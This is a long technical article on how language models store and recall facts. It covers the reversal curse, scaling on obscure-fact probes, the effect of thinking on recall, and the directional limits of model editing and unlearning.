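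Swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix gave a matrix that worked for "wife". This is unsurprising, because a matrix that scores every husband and wife correctly will do so whichever comes first. Kim and colleagues also multiplied the matrices for two relations, such as "husband" and "mother", and the product worked for "father". That result is more informative because the fitting did not require it.

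The editing test is the best evidence of a shared record. Kim and colleagues trained one layer of each model on a single statement that a woman had a new husband, and both models learned it. In the successful model, the edit usually carried over to answers about who the husband's wife was and who the children's father was, but in the failed model it almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices predicted how well edits carried over, with an R² of 0.94.

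The families made the task easier than reversing facts about celebrities. Everyone in a family had the same middle name and surname, so the question contained most of the answer, and the model only had to choose among a few first names. Kim and colleagues also say they don't know whether large pretrained models contain similar structures.

### Compression organised by subject

These results suggest that, under ordinary training, a model stores facts with their subject. It can then reuse a stored fact in many wordings and save space on related attributes of the same company. When a question starts from the other entity, the model behaves as if the fact were a new one that takes up its own memory and needs its own training. The model still compresses facts, but it misses the saving a family tree makes by recording each relation once for both directions.

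A shortage of memory does not seem to be enough to make a model store the two directions only once. Lu and colleagues' models were overfull and still stored them separately. Kim and colleagues' models had 206 million parameters for about 30,000 facts, so they had no need to save space, yet some of them connected the two directions when weight decay was strong. Basareh and colleagues found the saving only after tuning several settings, including weight decay. How training shapes the weights, and whether an entity has the same vector as a subject and as an answer, appear to matter more than how full the model is.

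None of these studies measured how much storage the two directions take in a large model trained on ordinary text. Researchers could do so by adding invented facts to the training data of a model close to its capacity, stating each fact in both directions, and comparing the bits stored with a control in which the two directions concern different people. Lu and colleagues used this comparison, but it would need the fuller tuning of Basareh and colleagues and names several tokens long to show whether the second direction has to take as much storage as the first.

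## Deployed models: facts that are missing and facts that are hard to reach

Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of most commercial models, so they have to infer what a model stores from its answers. In the 2023 experiment behind the Tom Cruise example, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, ten times per pair. It gave at least one right answer for only 33 per cent of the pairs, and it was right in 28 per cent of all attempts.

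The 33 per cent figure covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so forward accuracy on those pairs is 100 per cent by construction. This selection biases the comparison towards the forward direction, because some of the correct answers may have been lucky.

GPT-4 may also have withheld some answers, because OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals and the prompt gave it the option of replying "I don't know" when unsure. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama base models, which had no such training, and found that they too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

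The test can't separate the effects of direction and rarity, because many of the parents, like Mary Lee Pfeiffer, are rarely mentioned. GPT-4 must have stored something about her, since it can name her when asked for Tom Cruise's mother. But it may have seen her name too rarely to recall facts from it, whatever order the training text used. Berglund and colleagues suggest searching open training text for facts that appear in only one order, but outsiders can't search GPT-4's training text.

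Newer models show a smaller gap, though on different questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed that order. This doesn't show how far the reversal curse has weakened since GPT-4, because other pages may state many of these facts in the opposite order.

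### Obscure facts and model size

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measures how obscure a fact can be before models fail to recall it. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of a university, museum or sports club. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field, along with a paper, system, institution or co-author. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it can answer only if it has stored the facts. Since a model can hold only a few bits per parameter, Li expected larger models to answer more questions.

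Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log10(parameters) + constant.

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points to a model's score, and size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Some of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Their accuracy correlated more strongly with their total number of weights (R² = 0.67) than with the number used for each token (R² = 0.41), which suggests that the stored facts are spread across all the experts.

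Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on rare facts at a given model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that depend heavily on reasoning, it rose by about 2 points a month. Improvements in training have therefore helped small models much more with reasoning than with rare facts. The earlier comparison between BLOOM-176B and the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B seems to show the opposite, but BLOOM came out before this period, and that comparison mixed common and rare facts.

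The flat trend is some evidence for a limit on capacity. If small models missed rare facts only because they had too little training, better and longer training should have helped. But developers may not have added more text about obscure subjects, and the estimate's uncertainty range includes gains of up to 4 points a year.

Li's results also suggest that exposure to a particular fact matters more than the fame of its subject. Every text about a famous bridge gives its name, but few give the year it opened. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73 per cent of questions about names and 47 per cent of questions about founding years. For subjects with articles in five or fewer, they correctly answered 30 and 26 per cent.

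### Refusals and the choice of questions

In this test, "I don't know" scores zero, just like a wrong answer, so a cautious model's score is a lower bound on what it knows. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one refused 85 per cent. Li attributes most of the difference to refusals, although the test can't show whether Sonnet 4 still stores the answers. Models that always guess have an advantage, especially on questions about researchers, where naming the right field earns half a point even without supporting detail.

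An earlier version of the test deducted points for wrong answers. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers writing as Sturb and LawrenceC reported that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days. The revised version has no penalty and leaves out 89 flawed questions. Its size estimates for closed models are still very rough, but Sturb and LawrenceC found no improvement over time in any check they ran.

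Another complication is that the tiers are based on models' answers. Li chose six "landmark" models of increasing size and put each question in the tier of the smallest one that answered it correctly. Li dropped the question if a larger landmark got it wrong. The last column of the table shows how accuracy on each tier rose with size among the open models.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
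|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

Most open models can answer the easiest questions and few can answer the hardest, so model size matters most for questions of medium difficulty. An ideal compressor with limited memory would show a similar pattern, since it would store rarer facts as its memory grew.

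However, the choice of landmarks largely determines the figure of 15.9 points. If each landmark answered correctly only the questions up to its own tier, the smallest would score one-seventh and the trillion-parameter model five-sevenths. That is a rise of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or 17.3 points per tenfold increase. Landmarks with different spacing would have produced a different slope. The close fit is still informative, because the 93 models come from 19 developers and only five of the models helped to set the tiers. If the questions had been hard for the landmarks for reasons specific to those five models, the other models would not have followed the line so closely.

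The strongest models answer between 22 and 28 per cent of the questions in the hardest tier correctly, and the median model about 8 per cent. A question enters this tier only if every landmark model fails it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best models when Li built the test. This selection partly explains the low scores, so they don't measure what share of obscure facts in general a leading model lacks. The scores also include some lucky guesses. Nine of the questions are clearly too easy for the tier, and 64 per cent of the 201 models tested answered one of them.

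### Facts that an ordinary question doesn't bring out

A wrong answer to a short question may mean that the model lacks the fact or that the question is a poor cue for it. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

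To test encoding, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and asked it to continue. In a second version, a question about the bassist replaced the unfinished sentence. These passages averaged 116 words. To test recall, they asked four short questions without the passage, two about the bassist and two about the band. The model answered each prompt eight times and passed it if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either test with the passage, but as known only if it passed all four short questions.

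GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Thinking, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers, reduced these failures to 11 or 12 per cent.

Larger models encoded many more of the facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models neither encoded nor knew fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. The smallest model's failures also show that the passages don't give most of the answers away, although a stronger model may guess better from them.

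#### Popular and obscure pages

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. They conclude that for the best models, the main difficulty with rare facts is now recall rather than storage.

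The rules for passing could exaggerate this contrast, since a model needs one success out of two for encoding and four out of four for recall. If a model had a 96 per cent chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89 per cent chance for a rare one, with or without the passage, and the results were independent, it would appear to encode 99.8 per cent of the popular facts and 98.8 per cent of the rare ones, but to know 85 and 63 per cent. The same difference in difficulty would look like a tiny gap in encoding and a large one in recall. This is an extreme case, because results for the same fact are surely not independent. Comparing average scores with and without the passage would show how much of the contrast comes from the rules.

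#### Direct and reverse questions

The comparison of directions doesn't have this problem, because each direction has two questions and the model must pass both. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues still found a gap when they included facts that had failed the encoding test and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

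These reverse questions are easier than the one about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, because many contain extra details to make the answer unique. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could identify the film from Cortellesi's name without using a link from the festival to the film. The 9-point gap for GPT-5 may therefore understate the effect of direction.

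### What thinking recovers

Thinking narrowed both gaps. The table shows the share of encoded facts each model recalled and the share of its failures that thinking corrected.

| Model and questions | Without thinking | With thinking | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular pages | 84.6% | 95.9% | 73% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, rare pages | 63.3% | 83.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% | about 70% |
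| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% | about 73% |

Calderon and colleagues point out that the gains in percentage points are largest where direct recall is weakest. But the last column shows that thinking repaired about the same share of GPT-5's failures in each direction, so its benefit doesn't seem specific to reversal. It repaired a smaller share of Gemini-3-Pro's failures on rare facts than on popular ones, as we would expect if the model had stored some of the rare facts too coarsely.

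Thinking mostly helps with facts that are already in the weights. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those that failed the encoding test. It also made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, so greater variety in the guesses can't explain the gain. In Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, consistency fell.

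#### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They used three models that can answer with thinking on or off, and collected 100 answers to each question in each mode. All three models answered more questions correctly at least once with thinking on, in some cases nearly twice as many. If thinking only raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, 100 attempts without it should have produced nearly the same right answers.

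Some of the gain from thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Real thinking scored 27.9 and 56.9 per cent on nearly the same questions, so the filler produced most of the single-attempt gain. A single copy of the phrase helped less, and on SimpleQA-Verified, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler worsened results.

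Over many attempts, the content of the thinking mattered more than its length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its thinking, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. It answered correctly again. When given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

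They call this effect factual priming. One-way links would also produce the result in this example, because once the prompt lists the first nine kings in order, the tenth is the next item, like the next line of a poem.

Priming can mislead a model when the facts it recalls are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41 per cent of answers were right when every checked fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26 per cent when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions cause errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when attempts at the same question were compared.

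Models don't automatically reason in the way that best retrieves stored facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt tested four reasoning models on trivia with and without an instruction to think step by step. Recall was better with the instruction, which is unnecessary for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, also improved recall. Some failures to recall a fact therefore come from how developers train models to use their memory.

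### Why the two tests give such different scores

The best models encode nearly all of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but answer only about a quarter of Li's hardest questions. The choice of facts explains much of the difference. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that models were likely to have encoded, so they chose Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on. Li's hardest tier contains only questions that a leading model had failed.

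The encoding test also gives models more help than Li's questions do. It supplies a whole passage, while Li's questions include only enough detail to identify the subject, so a model may pass the encoding test with only a coarse record of the fact. Suppose there are 1,024 possible bassists, so that picking the right one takes 10 bits, and the weights hold 7 of those bits, which leaves eight candidates. If the passage narrows them down to one by mentioning Glasgow, 1985 and the names of the other members, the model passes the encoding test. A question with fewer clues may leave several candidates, and the model may choose the wrong one. "Encoded but hard to recall" and "stored too coarsely" then describe the same fact, so a 95 per cent encoding rate doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the facts are stored in full.

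The two tests also score refusals to answer differently. Calderon and colleagues leave them out of a question's score, while Li counts them as zero. Refusals were rare in Calderon and colleagues' test, but they were the main reason for low scores on some of Li's tiers.

Comparing models with and without thinking gives a rough check on whether Li's hardest facts are present but hard to reach. Across 30 such pairs, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. If the weights held many of the hardest facts, thinking should have helped the models recall some of them. The lack of benefit suggests these facts are mostly missing or very coarse, although thinking also made some models refuse more often.

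The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A leading model seems to store facts up to a certain level of obscurity, and larger models store more obscure facts. When a model gets a much better-known fact wrong, the error is usually a failure of recall. For facts beyond the limit, most of the information is not in the weights. We can't tell whether it was absent from the training text or lost in compression, because the developers of the leading models don't publish that text. Applying the encoding test to Li's hardest questions would show whether a passage from the source helps. For example, a model could be given an article about a museum that stops just before the founding year.

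### Checking candidates in the forward direction

Calderon and colleagues also asked each direct and reverse question in multiple-choice form, with four possible answers. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a two-way association should struggle with reverse questions in any format, so the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

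The argument doesn't account for how much the list of options helps. A model with only one-way links can check each option in the forward direction, as in the example of Pfeiffer's four possible sons. One reverse question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A transformer processes all four names before it answers, so it may be able to follow the link from each band to its members without writing out intermediate steps. It can also rule out Friends Again from the wording of the question, since the three musicians had left that group.

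One-way links could therefore produce high scores. If a model can follow the forward link for a share f of the facts and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy on reverse questions with four options is

f + (1 − f)/4.

With f at 0.83, close to GPT-5's rate on direct questions, that comes to 87 per cent. The same model could score zero on the open version of every reverse question. Training experiments show that this can happen in practice. Lin and colleagues' models had seen each fact in only one order and still often picked the right name from a list.

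Thinking could work in a similar way. To find Paterson's band, a model could list Glasgow bands from the mid-1980s and recall the members of each until it finds him. The clues in the question keep the list short. "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" offers fewer clues, although a model might guess that the answer is someone famous and start with actors. If each check takes about ten tokens, checking 1,000 people takes about 10,000. That is a lot of text for one fact, but it is within the 32,768-token limit that Gekhman and colleagues set for their models.

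Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that thinking also helps in other ways. They observed that the models' thinking often lists candidate answers. When they removed every fact that mentioned the right answer, the remaining facts helped less but still did considerably better than filler. Filler also raised accuracy, even though it contains no candidates. Both results can be explained without a two-way link, however. Related facts can lead forwards to the answer, as the list of kings did, and a model may be able to compare candidates internally while it processes filler. The questions also weren't designed to test reversal, so many may follow the usual order of the training text.

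Calderon and colleagues' questions could provide a stricter test. A model that can't pick Paterson from a list when given the band probably has no usable forward link. If it still picks the right band when given Paterson, and does so for many such facts, checking forwards is unlikely to explain its success. To test how thinking helps, researchers could teach a model invented facts in one order and vary how many people fit the clues in the reverse question. If the model has to propose and check candidates, it should need more text as that number grows, and fail more often when its thinking has a length limit. If it has a link it can use from either end, it should need about the same amount of text regardless of the number.

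## What the two patterns imply about what is compressed

Two common arguments about what language models compress each have a gap. The first is that the loss of rare facts shows that models compress facts, and the second is that the reversal curse shows that they don't compress relations.

### The argument from rare facts

1. A compressor that is short of memory loses rare facts first.
2. Language models do worst on rare facts.
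3. Therefore, language models are lossy compressors of facts.

Systems that compress nothing also do worst on rare facts, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, although both have good support. For example, a lookup table with unlimited room might have a 1 per cent chance of copying a fact each time the fact comes up. It would have a 10 per cent chance of holding the fact after 10 exposures, 63 per cent after 100 and almost 100 per cent after 1,000. A slow learner that needs many exposures to each fact would show a similar curve, as would a matrix of one-way links in which common links interfere with rare ones.

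The pattern is therefore weak evidence for compression. If a compressor would produce it 95 per cent of the time and these rivals 90 per cent of the time, observing it multiplies the odds of compression by only 1.06.

Errors that persist however long training continues are better evidence of limited memory. Lu and colleagues measured the largest number of facts that a small model could recall with at least 95 per cent accuracy. With fewer than about 35 passes over the data, the model could memorise almost nothing accurately, as we would expect of a slow learner. The number then rose and levelled off at about 1,000 passes, following the curve

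C(E) = C* − a e^(−bE),

where E is the number of passes, C* is the ceiling, and a and b are constants. When the researchers gave the model 10 per cent more facts than the ceiling, it still failed to memorise them all after 3,000 passes. A slow learner with room to spare should have succeeded.

The same study also supports forgetting as a rival explanation. When a model learned two types of facts one after the other, the later facts overwrote many of the earlier ones. An ideal compressor of a fixed dataset would not favour whatever came last. Limited capacity and forgetting probably both contribute to errors on rare facts in ordinary training text, since the model trains on a lot of other text between exposures to each fact.

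Better evidence that memory is limited would still not support the words "of facts" in the conclusion, because a store of sentences or one-way links would also lose its rare items once it was full.

### The argument from reversal

1. A model that had compressed relations could answer questions from either end.
2. Models trained on a fact in one order often can't answer from the other end.
3. Therefore, these models have not compressed relations.

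This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most objections are to the premise that compressing a relation makes it usable in either direction.

One objection is that a code can contain information that takes a lot of computation to extract. An example from *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) helps to show this. If the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9 are equally likely and written in the form 3 × 4 = 12, then from left to right each factor takes 3.17 bits and the product takes none, because it follows from the factors. From right to left, the 2 takes 2.75 bits, the 1 takes 1.58, the 4 takes 2 and the 3 takes none. The total is 6.34 bits in both directions.

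If large primes replace the digits, the totals are still equal in principle, but predicting from right to left requires factorising the product, which can be impossible in practice. A program that multiplies numbers therefore determines which factors go with every product but gives no quick way to find them.

The objection is sound, but accepting it means giving up much of what made the relational reading distinctive. A one-way link from Cruise to Pfeiffer also contains the reverse answer in this sense, because a search through candidates would find it. On the relational reading, a model was also supposed to be able to use the relation from either end. The reversal curse remains evidence against a two-way record that a model can use to answer an ordinary question, though not against a record that can be reversed only by a search.

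Another objection is that training rewards a model for compressing text, not relations. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are different strings. If the second string hardly ever occurs, being able to predict it barely improves compression.

### What an ideal text predictor would learn

This objection holds for a fixed file in which the reverse order never appears. It is weaker for a model that has to predict new text, because the two strings are related. Berglund and colleagues express the relation as an inequality. If the text contains "n is d", where n is a name and d a description, then

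P("d is n") > P("d′ is n′"),

where d′ and n′ are a description and a name that both occur in the text but have been paired at random. People vary the order of their sentences, so a page that states "A is B" makes it likelier that some other page states "B is A".

An ideal text predictor would use this to learn something about both orders from either one. But training GPT-3 on a fact that gave the name first did not make the name more likely after the description. The reversal curse is therefore a failure to compress text as well as relations.

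How much this failure adds to the total code length depends on how often the reverse order occurs. Suppose there are a million equally likely names, so that a model with no reverse link needs 19.9 bits to encode the right one. Suppose also that an ideal predictor that had seen the fact in the other order would give the right name a probability of 1/2, and so need only 1 bit. The model then uses 18.9 extra bits the first time the reversed statement appears. If one sentence in 1,000 were such a reversal and the average sentence took 80 bits, the extra bits would make up about 0.02 per cent of the total code length. A model could then compress text extremely well on average and still fail at almost every reversal.

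No one seems to have published a measurement of the real figure. In the closest result, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other the previous token. Claude Shannon noted in 1951 that the two tasks should in theory take the same number of bits. For models with about 405 million weights, the backward model's loss was 0.76 per cent higher in English and 2.65 per cent higher in French.

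This gap, however, measures how much harder text is to learn backwards. The researchers trained and tested the backward model in the same right-to-left order, so it never had to reverse the order in which it had learned a fact.

Measuring how many extra bits missed reversals require would take a different experiment. Researchers could search open training text for facts stated in only one order, then find newer documents that state them in the other order. They could compare the code length of the name in the newer document with and without the original statement in the prompt. Models are good at reversing statements in the prompt, so the difference would estimate the extra bits needed when a model relies on its weights alone.

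#### Why training misses the saving

The table of scores showed how an update on "A is B" can leave the reverse prediction unchanged. Berglund and colleagues call such an update "myopic" because it does not depend on any future need to predict A from B.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) connect this to an old finding about rats. Rats that explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there, but when they were hungry later, they went straight to the food. They had learned where the food was before this was useful to them, which psychologists call latent learning.

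Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" improves a model's answer to "Who did Plato teach?" but generally not to "Who taught Aristotle?". They expect this even if the model could predict that someone might ask the second question and could answer it correctly with the sentence in its prompt. On this account, a model may represent that people often reverse their sentences, but the training step doesn't use that information when it stores a new fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues' model failed despite its many two-way examples, which is consistent with this account.

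### Links organised by subject

A biographical dictionary has both of the weaknesses found in language models. It leaves out obscure people, and it may mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer only under "Cruise, Tom". Yet it compresses a great deal of text. An intermediate position between the relational and associative readings is that a language model similarly compresses text into links organised by subject, where the subject is usually the entity that the text names first.

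The redundancy tests of Lu and colleagues support this position. Their models saved space on a company's related attributes, which they would not have done if they stored facts as unrelated one-way links. The models did not save space on the two directions of a fact, as they should have if they stored a shared record of each relation.

Left-to-right reading is a possible mechanism. When a model reads "Tom Cruise's mother", its calculations at his name can't depend on the word "mother", which comes later. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes earlier research showing that models gather a subject's attributes at the position of its name, largely regardless of the relation, and select the relevant one just before they answer.

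Unlike left-to-right models, masked diffusion models can use text on both sides of a blank. In one of them, LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into whichever entity is visible, subject or object, and the early feed-forward layers use the combination to look up the fact. When the researchers let the subject's tokens attend only to the words for the relation, the attention layer kept 84 per cent of its effect on the answer. Organising facts by subject therefore seems to come from reading in one direction, and other kinds of language model need not do it.

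Some evidence doesn't fit this position. GPT-J's preference for cities that often appear near a person's name suggests that some "entries" are little more than lists of associated words. However, some of the small transformers trained by Kim and colleagues learned relations they could use in both directions, so transformers can do better than the organisation by subject that ordinary training tends to produce.

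### What to expect from common remedies

The two readings make different predictions about how much each remedy should help.

| Remedy | If one record serves both directions | If links run from subject to object |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | More rare facts, in both directions | More rare facts, but only in the trained direction |
| More wordings in the same order | Better recall in both directions | Better recall in the trained direction |
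| Reversed copies of some facts | May help with other facts too | Help only with the facts that were copied |
| Retrieval of documents | Mainly helps with rare or missing facts | Also supplies missing reverse answers |
| Thinking time | Needed mainly when the cue is weak | Needed to find and check candidates for reverse answers |

For the first three remedies, most training experiments support the right-hand column. Reverse accuracy stayed at or near zero when models were larger, when each fact appeared in 100 wordings, and when only half of the facts had reversed copies. The main exceptions are Kim and colleagues' models and the models Wang and Sun trained on whole concepts.

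Larger models don't necessarily get better at recalling what they store. In the Gemma 3 family, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that recall failures became more common as encoding improved, peaking at 40 per cent without thinking and 33 per cent with it. A bigger model stores more facts, so there are more that it can fail to recall.

Training on reversed text works well for the facts it covers. Golovneva and colleagues point out that reversed statements added during finetuning help only with the facts in the finetuning data, whereas reversing the pretraining text can cover general knowledge. However, the larger dataset takes more training, and if the model stores the two directions separately, the reversed facts also use more of its capacity. A developer with limited resources would gain most by reversing facts that the original text states in only one order.

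Lampinen and colleagues note that anyone who adds reversed or rewritten training text has to guess in advance which questions will matter. Retrieval avoids this guesswork by putting the original document back in the prompt, where the model can use it to answer questions nobody anticipated. In their tests, "oracle" retrieval, which stands in for a search system that finds the right material, improved performance on reversals and several other tasks. The models had to learn to use the retrieved text, and training examples in which earlier text helped with a later part were important for this.

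Real search systems are less reliable than an oracle, but reversal is not a special problem for them. An index that lists every word in a document will find a page about Tom Cruise's family from either his name or his mother's, while the model's weights support recall only from his name.

Thinking needs no extra documents or training text, but it makes every answer slower and more expensive. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, leading models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the tested facts only by thinking. A model can't easily tell when it needs to think, because it would have to recognise that its first answer is unreliable.

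### Editing a fact in one direction

Model editing changes a specific fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. As with Kim and colleagues' small transformers, the question is whether editing the forward answer also updates the reverse answer.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) built a test of this from Wikidata facts in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* and later extended it to newer models. For example, one edit changes the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" from France to England. When then asked for the capital of England, the edited model should answer Paris. The test includes only cases where the model gave the original answer to the reverse question before the edit, which in this example is London.

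After being edited with a method called AlphaEdit, the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 gave the new answer 98.45 per cent of the time in the forward direction and 0.88 per cent in reverse. It got 30.24 per cent right on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris. Those questions name both places, so a model can answer them by following the forward link from Paris.

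The reverse question in this test has a strong competing answer, London. The edit doesn't target London, which the model already links to England, so the edited model might have learned that Paris is a capital of England and still answer London. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues found that most editing methods didn't even raise the probability of the new reverse answer.

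Putting the edit in the prompt, along with worked examples, raised reverse accuracy to 51.78 per cent without changing the weights. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the original answer, which suggests that competition from that answer causes some of the failures.

Asking the edited model for the capital of France would be a cleaner test of shared storage. Before the edit, the model links Paris to France in both directions. If both links rely on a single record, changing the forward answer from France to England should also make the model less likely to name Paris as the capital of France. If the links are stored separately, the edit should not affect that answer.

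Editing methods can also explicitly write a fact in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that edits built from both sides of a statement raised accuracy on Xu and colleagues' reverse questions from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream-7B, another diffusion model. Published editing methods designed for left-to-right models raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. Because the successful method installs a separate value for each direction, its results don't show that editing a fact in one direction also changes it in the other.

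The small models of Kim and colleagues remain the best example of an edit that spreads, but they had learned an unusually clean set of family relations. For a large model trained on ordinary text, a reasonable default is to assume that when a fact is corrected, the reverse answer needs to be corrected and tested separately.

### Unlearning a fact in one direction

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove facts from a model, for example to protect someone's privacy. Direction matters here because a model that no longer reveals a fact in answer to one question may still reveal it when asked the reverse question.

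*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. For example, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and the reverse question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to a Llama model with 3 billion weights, at first training it only on direct questions. The table shows the share of facts that the model still revealed in answering at least one version of the question.

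| Method | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Reverse questions, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | n/a |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 96% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% |

After training on direct questions only, three methods left the reverse answers almost intact, while the other three removed nearly all of them. The broader training in the last column added reverse questions, along with a wider range of questions whose answers the model was supposed to keep. This fixed the problem for NPO, mostly fixed it for PDU, and made almost no difference for RMU.

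Separate links could explain the results for NPO, PDU and RMU, but so could a more superficial failure. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity, did so at every capitalised "Challenger" but not at "challenger" in lower case. RMU may fail on reverse questions only because, unlike direct questions, they don't contain the word that triggers the disruption, and the stored fact could be untouched in both directions.

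The reverse questions also all ask about the same topic. A model might recognise the Challenger disaster from a mention of a shuttle breaking apart after liftoff, without having stored the figure of 73 seconds. High reverse scores therefore don't show that the model retained all 25 facts.

The near-zero reverse scores of the other three methods don't show shared storage either. After unlearning, those models could answer none of the test's questions about other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, whereas the original model had answered 44 per cent of them. Suppressing everything to do with Challenger would remove the reverse answers whether or not the two directions shared storage.

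The comparison covers one topic and one small model, but it is enough to show that testing only direct questions is unsafe. A developer who wants a model to forget someone's address needs to ask it both where the person lives and who lives at that address.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that a fact may still be recoverable even when a model no longer gives it in answer to simple questions. The researchers recovered a substantial share of unlearned answers without teaching the models anything new. With five of the unlearning methods tested, questions that needed several steps of reasoning often recovered more than simple questions did. These methods seem to block common routes to a fact but leave much of the information in place.

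### What one failed question shows

A wrong answer is even weaker evidence that a fact is missing when nobody has tried to remove that fact. As a rough estimate based on the rates given earlier from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, out of 1,000 facts from obscure Wikipedia pages, Gemini-3-Pro would fail to recall about 347 that it had encoded and 55 that it hadn't. About six in seven of these failures would involve facts that the model could produce when given the right passage.

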